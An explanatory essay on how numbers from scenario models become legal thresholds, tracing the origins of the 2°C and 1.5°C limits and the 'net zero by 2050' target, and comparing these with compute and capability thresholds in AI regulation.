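# How numerical thresholds from scenario models become regulatory requirements

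## What a threshold is and the steps by which it becomes a requirement

In law and policy, a threshold is a number at which a duty begins, a permission ends, or an official has to act. Speed limits and tax brackets are familiar examples. Many thresholds come from custom or bargaining, but some, including many in climate policy, come from calculations about the future. Governments have committed to emissions cuts whose dates and percentages came from computer models. Since 2023, lawmakers have also begun to write thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly based on the amount of computation used to build an AI model. AI companies have set their own thresholds, based on tests of what a model can do.

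A figure from a climate model is valid only under the model's assumptions, but it becomes legally binding when a legislature enacts it in a statute. Before then, people may keep, replace or drop those assumptions, and what they do with them affects what the final rule can reasonably require.

### Scenarios and the models that produce them

A scenario is a consistent description of one possible future under stated assumptions. *Annex I* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives a longer version of this definition and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". *How Do 'Future Climate Scenarios' Shape Climate Science and Inform Policy?* (Merner, 2025) calls them "what-if" frameworks. A researcher who publishes a scenario with ten billion people claims only that if the population reaches that number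 and the other assumptions hold, emissions will be as the scenario describes.

An integrated assessment model is a computer model that combines the economy, energy, land use and the climate, and researchers use it to calculate emission scenarios. The IPCC's *Glossary* separates two classes. One includes the costs of climate damage, so that users can compare them with the costs of avoiding it, but represents the economy in less detail. The other represents energy, land use and their interactions in more detail, and the IPCC's emission scenarios now come from this class. *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026) explains that these detailed models can work without a full account of the damage because the user supplies a climate target and the model computes the cheapest way to meet it.

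Evans and Hausfather (2018) describe a model run in *Q&A*. The modellers first write down many assumptions, including how population and incomes grow, what a coal plant costs to build, how much oil is left and at what price, and how fast low-carbon technology can spread. Linked modules then pass results to one another. For instance, rising energy demand pushes up fuel prices in the energy module, and the higher prices then reduce demand. The simulated buyers and sellers generally have perfect information. In some models they also foresee the whole period, while other models solve each time step without regard to later ones. The run produces an emissions path, an energy mix and a total cost.

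They can put two sorts of question to such a model: "what would happen if...?" and "how could we get to...?". Climate targets belong with the "how could we get to" sort. The modellers' own association, the IAM Consortium, describes how they usually represent a temperature level, which is to cap the total amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that the simulated world may still emit. Reduced to a skeleton, the calculation for a model with full foresight looks like this:

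choose yearly emissions e₁, e₂, e₃, ... to minimise Σ Cₜ(eₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, subject to Σ eₜ ≤ B

Here Cₜ(eₜ) is the cost of holding emissions down to eₜ in year t, r is the discount rate (how much less a future cost counts than a present one) and B is the cap. The emissions figure for, say, 2040 is derived from the scenario and valid only under its assumptions. It changes if the costs, the discount rate or the cap change. The model cannot show that B was the right cap, because the modeller chose B as an input.

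A simple example shows how a threshold depends on the modeller's assumptions. Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year and the modeller allows 400 billion tonnes more. If emissions fall in a straight line, they must reach zero in 20 years, because they would average 20 billion tonnes a year. With a limit of 500 billion tonnes, they must reach zero in 25 years. They also have 25 years if the modeller keeps the limit at 400 billion tonnes but assumes that people later remove 100 billion tonnes from the air, since the net total is still 400 billion tonnes. The 20-year result is correct only for a straight-line decline, a limit of 400 billion tonnes and no later removal.

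Conditional results are not arbitrary, though. Céline Guivarch, a climate economist whom Evans and Hausfather interviewed, pointed to findings that are the same in every model, such as that the climate pledges countries had made by then were not enough to limit warming to 2°C. A finding like that holds under many different assumptions, which is usually not true of a precise percentage for a particular year.

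### Four jobs for a number

A target is a value to reach by a date. If a railway aims to run 95% of its trains on time by next year and manages only 93%, it has missed its target but has not broken a law. A limit is a value that nobody may exceed, like the speed limit on a motorway. A trigger is a value at which duties such as testing or reporting begin. For example, travellers may bring any amount of cash into the European Union, but they must declare it if they carry 10,000 euros or more. A rebuttable presumption is a legal conclusion that follows from a number unless the affected party disproves it. Common-law courts have traditionally presumed that a person nobody has heard from for seven years is dead, unless someone produces evidence that the person is alive.

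One law can contain several kinds of threshold. According to EUR-Lex's summary, *Cleaner air for Europe*, the EU's 2024 air quality directive sets limit values, which are maximum permissible levels of a pollutant, and target values, which governments must meet only where possible and without disproportionate cost. The directive also sets alert thresholds, and authorities that expect pollution to pass one need a short-term plan with emergency measures, such as keeping cars off the road or stopping construction work, according to the European Parliament's *Ambient air quality and cleaner air for Europe. Recast*. The consequences of missing a number are a better guide to whether it is a target than the presence of a date, because limit values have dates too.

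### What AI thresholds count

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take over 300 years to perform 10^25, and ten thousand such chips at full speed would take about twelve days. FLOP is a total and FLOP per second is a rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate its speed. Specialists also confuse the two. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the unit of compute thresholds as operations per second, although the thresholds it lists, from 10^24 to 10^26, are totals.

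Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model. Training means running a very large number of examples through a network and adjusting the strength of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). More training compute tends to produce a more capable model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that developers can estimate the total before training and others can verify it afterwards. So far this verification is mostly hypothetical, because regulators have relied on the figures that developers report (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Training compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do. Recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from extra computation when the model is used, according to the *International AI Safety Report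 2026*. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore lists "initial filter" as a function of compute thresholds, meaning that they identify the models that deserve a closer look.

The closer look is usually a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do, for example whether it helps novices with a dangerous task. Some evaluations resemble exams. In others the testers give the model a long practical task and count how often it finishes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026 on a simulated cyberattack called TLO, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI had a capability cut-off for hacking, a result at which it requires further safeguards. It judged that GPT-5.5 had reached the cut-off and added them. Anthropic had no cut-off for hacking, so the higher score set off nothing under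 its safety policy. (Anthropic did restrict Mythos Preview to selected organisations, as Epoch AI reported in June 2026, but no number had obliged it to.)

A threshold can be a limit, a trigger for oversight or the basis for a legal presumption, so knowing the number is not enough to know what a developer must do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name thresholds. In the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, training with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute would be illegal. In the proposals listed under Miotti and Aguirre, 10^25 FLOP triggers licensing or monitoring, and the ban begins at a level a hundred times higher. Under the EU's AI Act, the same threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties.

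### From calculation to requirement

A model result becomes an obligation in five steps: people calculate the figure, report it, adopt it, apply it to particular parties and eventually revise it. Real cases skip or repeat steps.

Calculating a threshold includes choosing the question and the assumptions, as well as doing the arithmetic. Some thresholds involve little calculation. The EU's 10^25 threshold was roughly the scale of the largest models at the time, according to estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. It therefore looks more like a decision about whom to cover than a calculation of when harm begins.

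Conditions get lost most easily in reporting. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, observes that the assumptions and limitations of scenarios "often do not travel with them", even when the original publication states them. For example, the IPCC explicitly recommended that researchers use the full range of its six 1992 scenarios, but many took a single high-emission scenario as their baseline.

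Adopting a threshold is a decision by someone with authority, and it brings in values that no model contains. Detlef van Vuuren, who helps to run the modellers' association, told Evans and Hausfather that scenarios are meant to support choices between policies, not to serve as blueprints for them. The people choosing may not know scenarios well. Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues, in *Science-policy* (2025), surveyed the officials who act as national contact points for the UN climate convention. Of the 44 who answered the question, 12 either did not know emission scenarios or were unsure what they express. The sample is small, and only about a fifth of the officials responded to the survey. But officials from rich countries were over-represented and more familiar with scenarios, so the true share of officials who are unfamiliar or unsure may well be higher.

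Applying the number means working out what a figure for the whole world, or for a whole class of AI models, requires of one state or company. The IPCC notes that dividing a global carbon budget among countries or emitters depends strongly on equity and other value judgements. An AI threshold raises a similar but more technical problem, because someone has to decide which operations count towards a developer's total.

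A threshold's effect can change when regulators revise the number, or when they leave it alone while the thing it measures changes. The EU has cut its annual limit for airborne fine particles from 25 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre, to be met by 2030, as Balkan Green Energy News' *European Union strengthens air quality standards* reports. In AI, training compute grows faster than the rules change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that pace, a threshold set at ten times the training compute of the largest existing model would cover the newest models after about twenty months. A 2023 US executive order used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, more than any model then known had used, and the largest training runs had probably passed it by 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines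 AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### Three senses of "binding"

People who call a number "binding" may mean that a valid legal rule attaches a duty or a consequence to it. The EU's limit for fine particles is binding in this sense because governments that exceed it must draw up a plan and bring pollution back within the limit in a fixed time.

They may mean instead that a court can enforce it, which depends on who has the right to sue and what a judge may order. Under the air quality directive, according to EUR-Lex, citizens and campaign groups can challenge air quality plans in court, and individuals can claim compensation for damage to their health if the authorities broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Other laws impose a duty on a government without giving anyone a way to sue over it, but the duty is still legally binding.

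Or they may mean that people treat the number as binding even though no law requires them to. The World Health Organization recommends no more than 5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, half the new EU ceiling. Balkan Green Energy News calls this figure the organisation's "limit", though it is not legally binding. Companies also build climate plans around scenario results, and OpenAI's cut-off for hacking is a voluntary commitment.

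A threshold that is voluntary now may later matter in court, even if no legislature adopts it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a developer's voluntary safety commitments might give rise to a duty of care, and that a judge could then consider training compute when deciding whether a harm was foreseeable. This is a prediction about courts rather than a report of cases.

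### Four questions to put to any number

1. What calculation produced it? It may be a single model run, a median of many, a measurement of what already exists, or no calculation at all. Legislatures are entitled to pick round numbers, but then nobody should defend the number as a scientific result.

2. What conditions did it carry? A remaining carbon budget, as the IPCC defines it, needs a warming level, a probability of staying below that level, a starting date and an allowance for gases other than CO2. Leave out any of them and the tonnage is no longer usable.

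3. What is its legal status? The answer should give the number's job (target, limit, trigger or rebuttable presumption), the people it binds, and whether anyone can go to court over it.

4. Who can change it? The European Commission can move the AI Act's compute threshold up or down by a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the legislature has given it. The American 10^26 lost its force when President Trump revoked the order that contained it. A company can usually rewrite its own cut-off whenever it chooses.

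## Where the 2°C and 1.5°C limits came from

The best-known numbers in climate policy are the two temperature limits in Article 2 of the 2015 Paris Agreement. Its parties aim to hold global warming "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Politicians and journalists often say that scientists or models calculated these limits. Anyone can check this by tracing each number back through earlier documents to where it first appears. The number is an input if somebody chose it as one of a model's assumptions, a result if it appears only after the model has run, and a judgement if the document contains no model and only gives people's reasons for it.

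### Nordhaus and the range of past climates

The limits trace back to William Nordhaus, an American economist who wanted to know what it would cost to limit the CO2 in the air. He needed a limit for his model and knew of nobody who had proposed one, so he turned to the history of the climate in *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (Nordhaus, 1975). He thought it reasonable to keep the effects of CO2 within the normal range of long-term variation. Distinct climates of the past had differed by about 5°C, and the present one was already near the warm end. Another 2 or 3°C would take the world outside anything observed for several hundred thousand years.

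This 2°C figure was a judgement based on a comparison with the past, and it was given as 2 or 3°C. It was relative to the temperature of the 1970s, whereas the Paris limits are relative to pre-industrial levels.

The limit that went into the model was a different one, a doubling of the CO2 concentration, which Nordhaus expected to warm the world by somewhere between 0.6 and 2.4°C. His model looked for the cheapest way to supply the world's energy over six periods of 25 years. To this he added one more condition:

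M(t) ≤ S

Here M(t) is the mass of carbon in the lower atmosphere in period t, and S is the cap. He solved the model with S at 150, 200 and 300 per cent of the original concentration, and the total discounted costs were 93, 37 and 15 billion dollars at 1970 prices. Under the 200 per cent cap, the model made no cuts to emissions in the periods centred on 1970 and 1995. It cut them from 36.6 to 29.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year in the period centred on 2020, and from 75.5 to 10.7 billion in the next period.

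The model calculated those costs and dates from the doubling cap, which was an input, and it also produced solutions for the other two caps. A model of this kind can show that a cap is impossible to meet, which would be useful information about the cap. But Nordhaus's model ignored existing power stations and other equipment, so it could meet almost any cap by switching fuels. He had to add his own judgement that even a crash programme to give up fossil fuels would take about 25 years.

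Nordhaus himself called his way of setting the limit "deeply unsatisfactory" and the limits "rough guesses". In 1977 he repeated the passage about past climates in a second paper and added a graph showing projected warming rising past the estimated maximum of the last 100,000 years. Jaeger and Jaeger (2010) reproduce the graph in *Three Views of Two Degrees* and regard it as the first suggestion of 2°C as a critical limit for climate policy, although for Nordhaus it was a side remark. The graph shows temperature relative to the 1850–84 average, while the text still uses the 1970s as its baseline. The baselines differ by only some tenths of a degree, but differences of that size became important later.

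### The German calculation of 1995

Little came of the remark for about ten years. In 1990 an international group of advisers on greenhouse gases gave a new reason for the number, saying they expected the risk of grave damage to ecosystems to grow rapidly above 2°C. As Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) points out, the same report warned that unpredictable responses might begin beyond 1°C, so the advisers can't have thought of 2°C as safe. Two researchers, Vellinga and Swart, also used 2°C in a "traffic light" scheme as the point where climate change becomes dangerous. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, read this as a more or less arbitrary value for showing how such a scheme could work.

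The nearest thing to a calculation of the limit came from the German Advisory Council on Global Change, known by its German initials WBGU, which advises the federal government. It appeared in WBGU's *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), a statement for the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention. The council started from the warmest global average of the last interglacial period, 16.1°C, and allowed half a degree more. It then subtracted the average temperature of the day:

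16.1 + 0.5 − 15.3 = 1.3°C of further warming

Jaeger and Jaeger add the 0.7°C by which the world had already warmed since pre-industrial times, and this gives 2.0°C.

The sum is correct, but the half degree in it is a choice the council made to be generous when it widened the range at both ends. Without it, the same sum gives 0.8°C of further warming, or 1.5°C in all. With a full degree, it gives 2.5°C in all. In this calculation, the council's allowance therefore accounts for the whole difference between the 1.5°C and 2°C now in the Paris Agreement. Treating the last interglacial as the boundary is also a value judgement, which WBGU derived from a principle it called the preservation of Creation.

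The council's other principle was to avoid unreasonable costs, and it used this to set a second limit, on the speed of warming. It took 5% of world output as the most that societies could bear. Most published estimates put the yearly damage from a doubling of CO2 at 1 to 2%, but they left out droughts, floods and storms. Allowing for these, the council judged that warming of 0.2°C per decade could cost the full 5%. It noted that some countries, such as Bangladesh and the island states, would probably suffer far more than average.

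The modelling started only after the permitted temperatures were set. It worked backwards from those limits to the total emissions that would keep the climate within them. The total was just under 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon (one tonne of carbon is equivalent to about 3.7 tonnes of CO2), or perhaps 2,000 billion with slightly different but still plausible parameters. Either way, emissions had to fall almost to zero over several centuries. Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues later set out the method in English in *The Tolerable Windows Approach*. With 2°C as the input, their model gave about 1,550 billion tonnes of carbon. They write that such thresholds generally rest on "political or societal judgments", which science can inform.

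### From the EU Council to Paris

The German statement mattered politically because, according to Jaeger and Jaeger, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who later chaired the council, convinced Angela Merkel of the 2°C limit while she was Germany's environment minister. On 25 June 1996 the EU's environment ministers met in Luxembourg and agreed a position for the next round of UN climate talks, as the British minister John Gummer told Parliament (Hansard, 1996). The ministers declared that the global average temperature should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level, and that CO2 concentrations below 550 parts per million (ppm) should "therefore" guide the world's efforts.

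That "therefore" needs checking, since it turns a temperature into a concentration. A common approximation is

warming ≈ s × log₂(C / 280)

where C is the CO2 concentration in ppm, 280 is its pre-industrial value, and s is the climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling. At 550 ppm the formula gives 2°C only if s is about 2. Cointe and colleagues report that the usual range for s was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a best guess between 2.5 and 3. With those values 550 ppm leads to between 2.4 and 2.9°C, before anyone counts methane and the other gases.

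The IPCC made the conversion more carefully in 2001. It equated 2°C roughly with 450 ppm of CO2, or with 550 ppm if the other greenhouse gases are included as CO2 equivalents. A reader who treated 550 ppm of CO2 as equivalent to 2°C would have been aiming at nearly 3°C, though the ministers' text isn't strictly wrong, because it says "lower than 550". The 2°C limit was a judgement, whereas the 550 ppm figure was derived, and was stated without the condition that it includes the other gases.

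The next big step was the accord that leaders drafted at the 2009 Copenhagen conference, which recognises "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The accord was not legally binding, and the conference merely took note of it. Cointe and colleagues found no clear statement by scientists that warming should stay below 2°C. The IPCC's 2001 report had mentioned the figure, but as something the EU had adopted, and added that this did not imply agreement that the level was desirable.

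Cointe and colleagues argue that 2°C survived the negotiations because it was the only number the parties could agree on. Before Copenhagen, the parties had been discussing a set of connected numbers that would have tied the long-term goal to action. The temperature was the easiest of these to understand, but also the vaguest and least directly binding.

A year later, in Cancún, governments formally committed themselves to holding warming below 2°C. Article 2 of the Paris Agreement then put the number into a treaty, tightened it to "well below" and added 1.5°C. The article gives no date, no probability of success and no method for measuring the temperature, and it does not define "pre-industrial". Its 2°C is a limit, but the article does not divide the effort among countries. (The International Court of Justice has since treated 1.5°C as the primary goal.)

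### Whether anyone calculated 2°C

None of these documents contains a model that produced 2°C. Integrated assessment models that include climate damage can compute a best level of warming. Nordhaus, the economist who gets the credit for 2°C, later used such a model with Joseph Boyer. In their 2000 work, warming on the best path passed 2°C towards the end of this century and was still rising.

In 2005 the European Commission defended the limit on economic grounds, claiming that the benefits of holding warming to 2°C outweighed the costs. This may well be true, but it may be just as true of 1.5°C or 3°C, so it doesn't show that 2°C is best. Jaeger and Jaeger used the Commission's figures to roughly compare the extra costs and extra benefits of a tighter limit, and their results suggested a limit of 1°C or even 0.5°C. The Commission had not discounted future damage, and if one does, Nordhaus's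 higher numbers become plausible again. Such a model can calculate a limit only after somebody has decided what future damage is worth today, and the result depends heavily on that decision.

Physical tipping points don't single out 2°C either. One project that Jaeger and Jaeger describe studied the Atlantic circulation, the ocean currents that warm the regions around the North Atlantic. Its simulations suggested that the circulation would survive warming of up to 2.5°C. The experts it consulted gave estimates of the chance of a breakdown this century ranging from 0 to 80%. James Hansen and colleagues, looking at ice and sea level, argued for a limit well below 2°C.

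Scientists proposed 2°C as a reasonable place to stop, and governments adopted it. The number was not arbitrary, since it was based on evidence about past climates and about risks that grow with warming. But that evidence could not show that 2°C was a better limit than a slightly lower or higher one.

### How 1.5°C came in

When the EU proposed 2°C in UN talks in the mid-2000s, it was almost alone in putting a number on the long-term goal. Cointe and colleagues report that the Alliance of Small Island States, representing the islands that the German council had mentioned in passing, took up the number in 2007 only to call it insufficient. At Copenhagen the islands and their supporters campaigned under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". The Copenhagen accord and the Cancún decision both kept 2°C but promised a review that would consider 1.5°C, and in Paris the lower number entered the treaty.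 This was a judgement about whose losses count, since a limit that looks acceptable when damage is averaged over the world economy may still mean the loss of a country a few metres above the sea.

Modellers had produced very few scenarios for 1.5°C by then. After Paris, governments asked the IPCC for a report on it, which appeared in 2018. Modelling groups lowered the cap B in the previous section's calculation and looked for paths that still met it. They often had to change other assumptions too, such as how fast clean technology can spread or how much CO2 people will later remove from the air.

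Lisette van Beek and colleagues, who have studied this episode, call it "political calibration", meaning that modellers keep adjusting their work to what policymakers are asking, while policymakers take up what the models show. There is nothing improper in this, since "How could we get to 1.5°C?" is a fair question for modellers to answer. The resulting scenarios are evidence about whether 1.5°C is feasible, though only as good as the assumptions that made it reachable. The number of such scenarios is not evidence that 1.5°C is the right limit, because the modellers made them on request.

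### The dispute over a single limit

Jaeger and Jaeger use an idea from game theory to explain why anyone should keep to a limit that nobody calculated. If a dozen strangers must meet somewhere in Paris at noon on Sunday and cannot talk beforehand, many of them will go to the Eiffel Tower because they expect the others to think of it, even if it is not the best place to meet. Game theorists call such a place a focal point. Similarly, a city may set its speed limit at 50 km/h, though 47 or 53 would do about as well, because drivers need one number that everybody knows. On this view, 2°C is useful because governments, companies and cities can all orient themselves by it, and they can revise it once they have some experience of cutting emissions.

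This is a good reply to the complaint that 2°C is no better than 1.9°C. Whether it helps with the climate depends on whether governments all want to cooperate, as the strangers in Paris all want to meet. A government may instead hope that others will cut emissions while it saves itself the expense, and a well-known number doesn't remove that incentive. Jaeger and Jaeger recognize this problem. They argue that an economy can settle into a low-emission state that is no poorer than the present one, so countries that move first need not lose by it, and they cite a study of Germany in support. The focal-point argument depends on this claim, at least for countries that care mainly about cost.

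David Victor, a political scientist, criticized the goal for a different reason. In 2009 he called it a political delusion because the world was likely to overshoot it. Jaeger and Jaeger reply that drivers also exceed speed limits, and nobody takes this as an argument against having them. But speeding drivers can be fined, and there is no equivalent penalty for exceeding the warming limit. In 2014 Victor and the space physicist Charles Kennel urged governments to abandon the goal because they thought an unattainable target let politicians look ambitious while doing little.

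Measured warming has since made this objection harder to dismiss. The World Meteorological Organization estimates that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, making it the first calendar year above 1.5°C, and that 2025 was a little over 1.4°C warmer. Scientists usually take the Paris limit to refer to an average over about two decades, so one year above 1.5°C does not breach it. The organisation's estimates of long-term warming in 2024 ranged from 1.34 to 1.41°C. Human activity now adds roughly 0.27°C per decade, and at that rate the long-term average would reach 1.5°C around 2030 and 2°C in the late 2040s.

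Oliver Geden, a German policy researcher, objects that a temperature limit is hard to act on. No government controls the global temperature, so none can be said to have missed the limit, and each can claim its own policy is compatible with it. He prefers a goal of zero emissions, which one can check country by country. The German council had also moved in this direction. WBGU's *Climate Protection as a World Citizen Movement* (2014) recommended zero CO2 emissions from fossil fuels by 2070 at the latest, a goal that would apply to every country, company and citizen.

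Defenders of the temperature limit can correctly answer that the 2070 date came from the 2°C limit. A temperature limit determines how soon CO2 emissions must reach zero. The zero target, which defines what each party has to do, doesn't depend on the limit, because emissions have to fall to about zero for warming to stop at any level. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to.

The complaint that people credit 2°C with a scientific basis it lacks is really about the wording of the Copenhagen accord. Jaeger and Jaeger accept that scientists brought the number into politics, sometimes without meaning to. They see nothing wrong with this, because researchers may make proposals and facts and values are too entangled to separate strictly. That is a fair defence of the scientists who proposed the limit, but not of a text that presents the proposal as "the scientific view". Such wording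 gives a government that dislikes the limit a reason to dispute the science, when it actually disagrees about how much risk to accept.

One objection to the 2°C limit is that a single number leaves too much out. People have measured surface temperature for more than a century, and it rises almost in proportion to total CO2 emissions, but it does not capture ocean acidification or the heat the oceans absorb. Victor and Kennel wanted governments to watch a set of planetary "vital signs". Carbon Brief quotes a reply from the climate scientist Thomas Stocker, who thought the strength of 2°C was that it was simple and easy to communicate. Jaeger and Jaeger also preferred 2°C on its own to a combination with a limit on warming per decade, and they thought it a much better focal point than 1.5°C. Five years later, the Paris negotiators wrote both temperatures into one article, so there are now two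 focal points to choose from.

The treaty does not include the German council's limit on warming per decade. The council had set that limit at 0.2°C, in the same calculation that allowed 1.3°C of further warming. The present rate of about 0.27°C per decade exceeds it.

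## Getting one target out of many scenarios: net zero by 2050

A temperature limit does not specify a deadline for cutting emissions, and governments and companies wanted one after the Paris Agreement. Most of them took it from one sentence in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C. Allen, Babiker and colleagues wrote in the report's summary for policymakers, *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*, that in model pathways with no or limited overshoot of 1.5°C, global net CO2 emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

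A pathway is the course of emissions in a scenario. Overshoot means warming passes 1.5°C for a time, then falls back. Net zero CO2 means people take as much CO2 out of the air as they put in. The 2030 cut and the net zero date both came with ranges, 40 to 60% for the cut and 2045 to 2055 for the date. The next sentence of the summary gave the figures for 2°C as a cut of about 25% by 2030 and net zero around 2070, so anyone who picked 2050 had already picked 1.5°C, the lower of the two Paris temperatures.

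### Where 45% and 2050 came from

The IPCC used scenarios that modelling teams submitted in response to a call from the modellers' association. Teams could submit results that a journal had accepted by 15 May 2018, and some reports also qualified. According to the relevant chapter's supplementary material (IPCC, 2019), teams submitted 529 scenarios from 19 modelling frameworks. The assessors dropped 14 that stopped before 2100, 80 that left out gases needed to calculate the warming, and another 24 in which land use was already absorbing more CO2 than it released by 2020, which they considered implausible. That left 411 scenarios.

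Next they ran each scenario's emissions through a simple climate model called MAGICC. Nobody knows exactly how much warming a tonne of CO2 causes, so MAGICC produces a spread of outcomes for each scenario, and from the spread one can read the chance of staying below 1.5°C. Rogelj, Shindell and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigation Pathways Compatible with 1.5°C in the Context of Sustainable Development*, used these chances to sort the scenarios into classes:

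| Class | Chances according to MAGICC | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5°C | 50–66% chance of staying below 1.5°C all century | 9 |
| 1.5°C, low overshoot | At least an even chance of being below 1.5°C in 2100, but a 50–67% chance of passing it earlier | 44 |
| 1.5°C, high overshoot | At least an even chance of being below 1.5°C in 2100, but more than a 67% chance of passing it earlier | 37 |
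| 2°C | At least an even chance of staying below 2°C all century | 132 |
| Above 2°C | Less than an even chance of staying below 2°C | 189 |

The famous sentence covers only the 53 scenarios in the top two rows. In 44 of them, the world is more likely than not to pass 1.5°C at some point, though by less than about 0.1°C. None of the 411 scenarios had more than a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C throughout. The chapter also counted the 37 high-overshoot scenarios as consistent with 1.5°C, but the summary left them out of the headline figures. These cut-offs are choices, and Rogelj and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of likelihood depends on how much risk one wants to avoid.

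The 45% and 2050 figures are roughly medians. The median date is the middle one when the scenarios are ordered by the year they reach net zero. The ranges cover the middle half of the scenarios, so about a quarter reach net zero before 2045 and about a quarter after 2055. For the 2030 figure, the assessors also excluded 33 scenarios from three modelling frameworks because their greenhouse gas totals for 2010 fell outside the range the IPCC had accepted. The 45% may therefore be based on fewer than 53 scenarios.

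The 2050 figure comes from scenarios that modellers had published by May 2018 and chose to submit. It covers only those with at least an even chance of ending the century below 1.5°C and at most a two-thirds chance of exceeding it earlier. About half of these scenarios reach net zero CO2 by 2050, which people shortened to "net zero by 2050".

### Why the median is not a probability

The range 2045–2055 comes from scenarios that modellers had already published, a set the IPCC calls "an ensemble of opportunity". It can't be read as a margin of error that very probably contains the true deadline. A pollster can give a margin of error because she picks people at random from a known population. Nobody gave each possible future a known chance of being included in the IPCC's set, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

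Suppose five teams each submit one scenario, with net zero in 2042, 2046, 2050, 2054 and 2058. The median is 2050. The last team then submits four more variants of its run, with slightly different assumptions about bioenergy, all reaching net zero in 2058. The median of the nine scenarios is now 2058, eight years later, though nobody has learned anything new about the climate or the economy.

The real set was lopsided in this way. One family of models, REMIND, supplied 93 of the 411 scenarios, while the International Energy Agency's World Energy Model supplied one. REMIND and another model, POLES, together account for 24 of the 53 scenarios behind the headline. The assessors knew about this, and for a table of climate results they removed duplicates that would have tilted the ranges towards a single study. But variants of one model share most of its assumptions about what things cost and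 how fast they can change, even though they are not duplicates.

Different models can also produce similar results because their users gave them the same input. Some large multi-model studies in the set used a cap of 400 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO2 for the years 2011 to 2100. In one, CD-LINKS, it covered all CO2 emissions. The world emitted about 290 Gt between 2011 and 2017, which left about 110 Gt for the rest of the century, less than three years of emissions at that rate. A model could meet such a cap only by removing a lot of CO2 later. If several models with this cap reach net zero at about the same time, the cap is part of the reason.

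The set also excludes runs in which the model found no way to meet the target, since these have no net zero date and can't affect the median. In one of the studies, six teams tried to get warming below 1.5°C by 2100 in several imagined worlds. All six succeeded in a world of low population and modest energy use, and four succeeded in a middle-of-the-road world. None succeeded in a world of regional rivalry, with high population and little cooperation. One team tried and failed, three did not try because an easier target had already proved out of reach, and two did not model that world. The 53 scenarios therefore come disproportionately from worlds in which the target is easier to meet, and the headline figure does not show this.

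Modellers use MAGICC to estimate the probability of staying below 1.5°C if emissions follow a given path. The share of scenarios that reach net zero by some year is not a probability of this kind, because it mostly reflects what modellers decided to study. The published range for the net zero date also leaves out uncertainty about the climate. Rogelj and colleagues estimate that this could move the date by 15 to 20 years in either direction, compared with only five years each way in the headline range.

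Some features appear in nearly all the scenarios, such as an almost carbon-free electricity supply by around mid-century. But Rogelj and colleagues distinguish features that are "consistent" with 1.5°C from features it requires. To show that a feature is required, a modeller has to search for scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C without it and find none, and taking the median of a set of scenarios does not do this.

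### One budget, several dates

The date also depends on the path that emissions take, even when the carbon budget is fixed. Take again the world that emits 40 Gt a year, now starting in 2020 with 500 Gt left, the figure that Parris, Anger-Kraavi and Peters (2023), in *Does a change in the ‘global net zero’ language matter?*, use for a similar exercise. A straight-line fall takes 25 years, as before, or in general:

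T = 2B / E

Here E is the yearly emissions at the start, B is the budget and T is the number of years until emissions reach zero. If emissions instead fall by the same fraction d every year, the total is

E + E(1 − d) + E(1 − d)² + ... = E / d

and this comes to 500 Gt when d is 8%. The yearly amounts get smaller and smaller but never reach zero.

| Budget from 2020 | Path | Emissions in 2030 | Net zero |
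|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Gt | Straight line from 2020 | 24 Gt (40% lower) | 2045 |
| 400 Gt | Straight line from 2020 | 20 Gt (50% lower) | 2040 |
| 500 Gt | Level until 2025, then a straight line | 27 Gt (33% lower) | 2040 |
| 500 Gt | 8% less every year | 17 Gt (57% lower) | Never |

The last path has the deepest cut by 2030 and stays within the same budget as the first, but its emissions are still about 3 Gt in 2050, so it misses a target of net zero by that year. In the third row, a five-year delay moves the deadline five years earlier. Without knowing the path, you can therefore tell very little from a net-zero date about cumulative emissions, which largely determine the warming.

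The net-zero date implied by the IPCC's own carbon budgets also depends on the chosen chance of staying below 1.5°C. The 2018 report gave a budget of 580 Gt of CO2 from the start of 2018 for an even chance, and 420 Gt for a two-thirds chance. Rogelj and colleagues convert these into about 30 and 20 years until net zero. "Around 2050" therefore corresponds to a roughly even chance, while a two-thirds chance would have required a target in the late 2030s. Using a different measure of global temperature raises the two budgets to 770 and 570 Gt. Parris and colleagues point out that many of the scenarios reach net zero later than a straight-line fall in emissions would suggest, because they pass 1.5°C first and remove CO2 afterwards.

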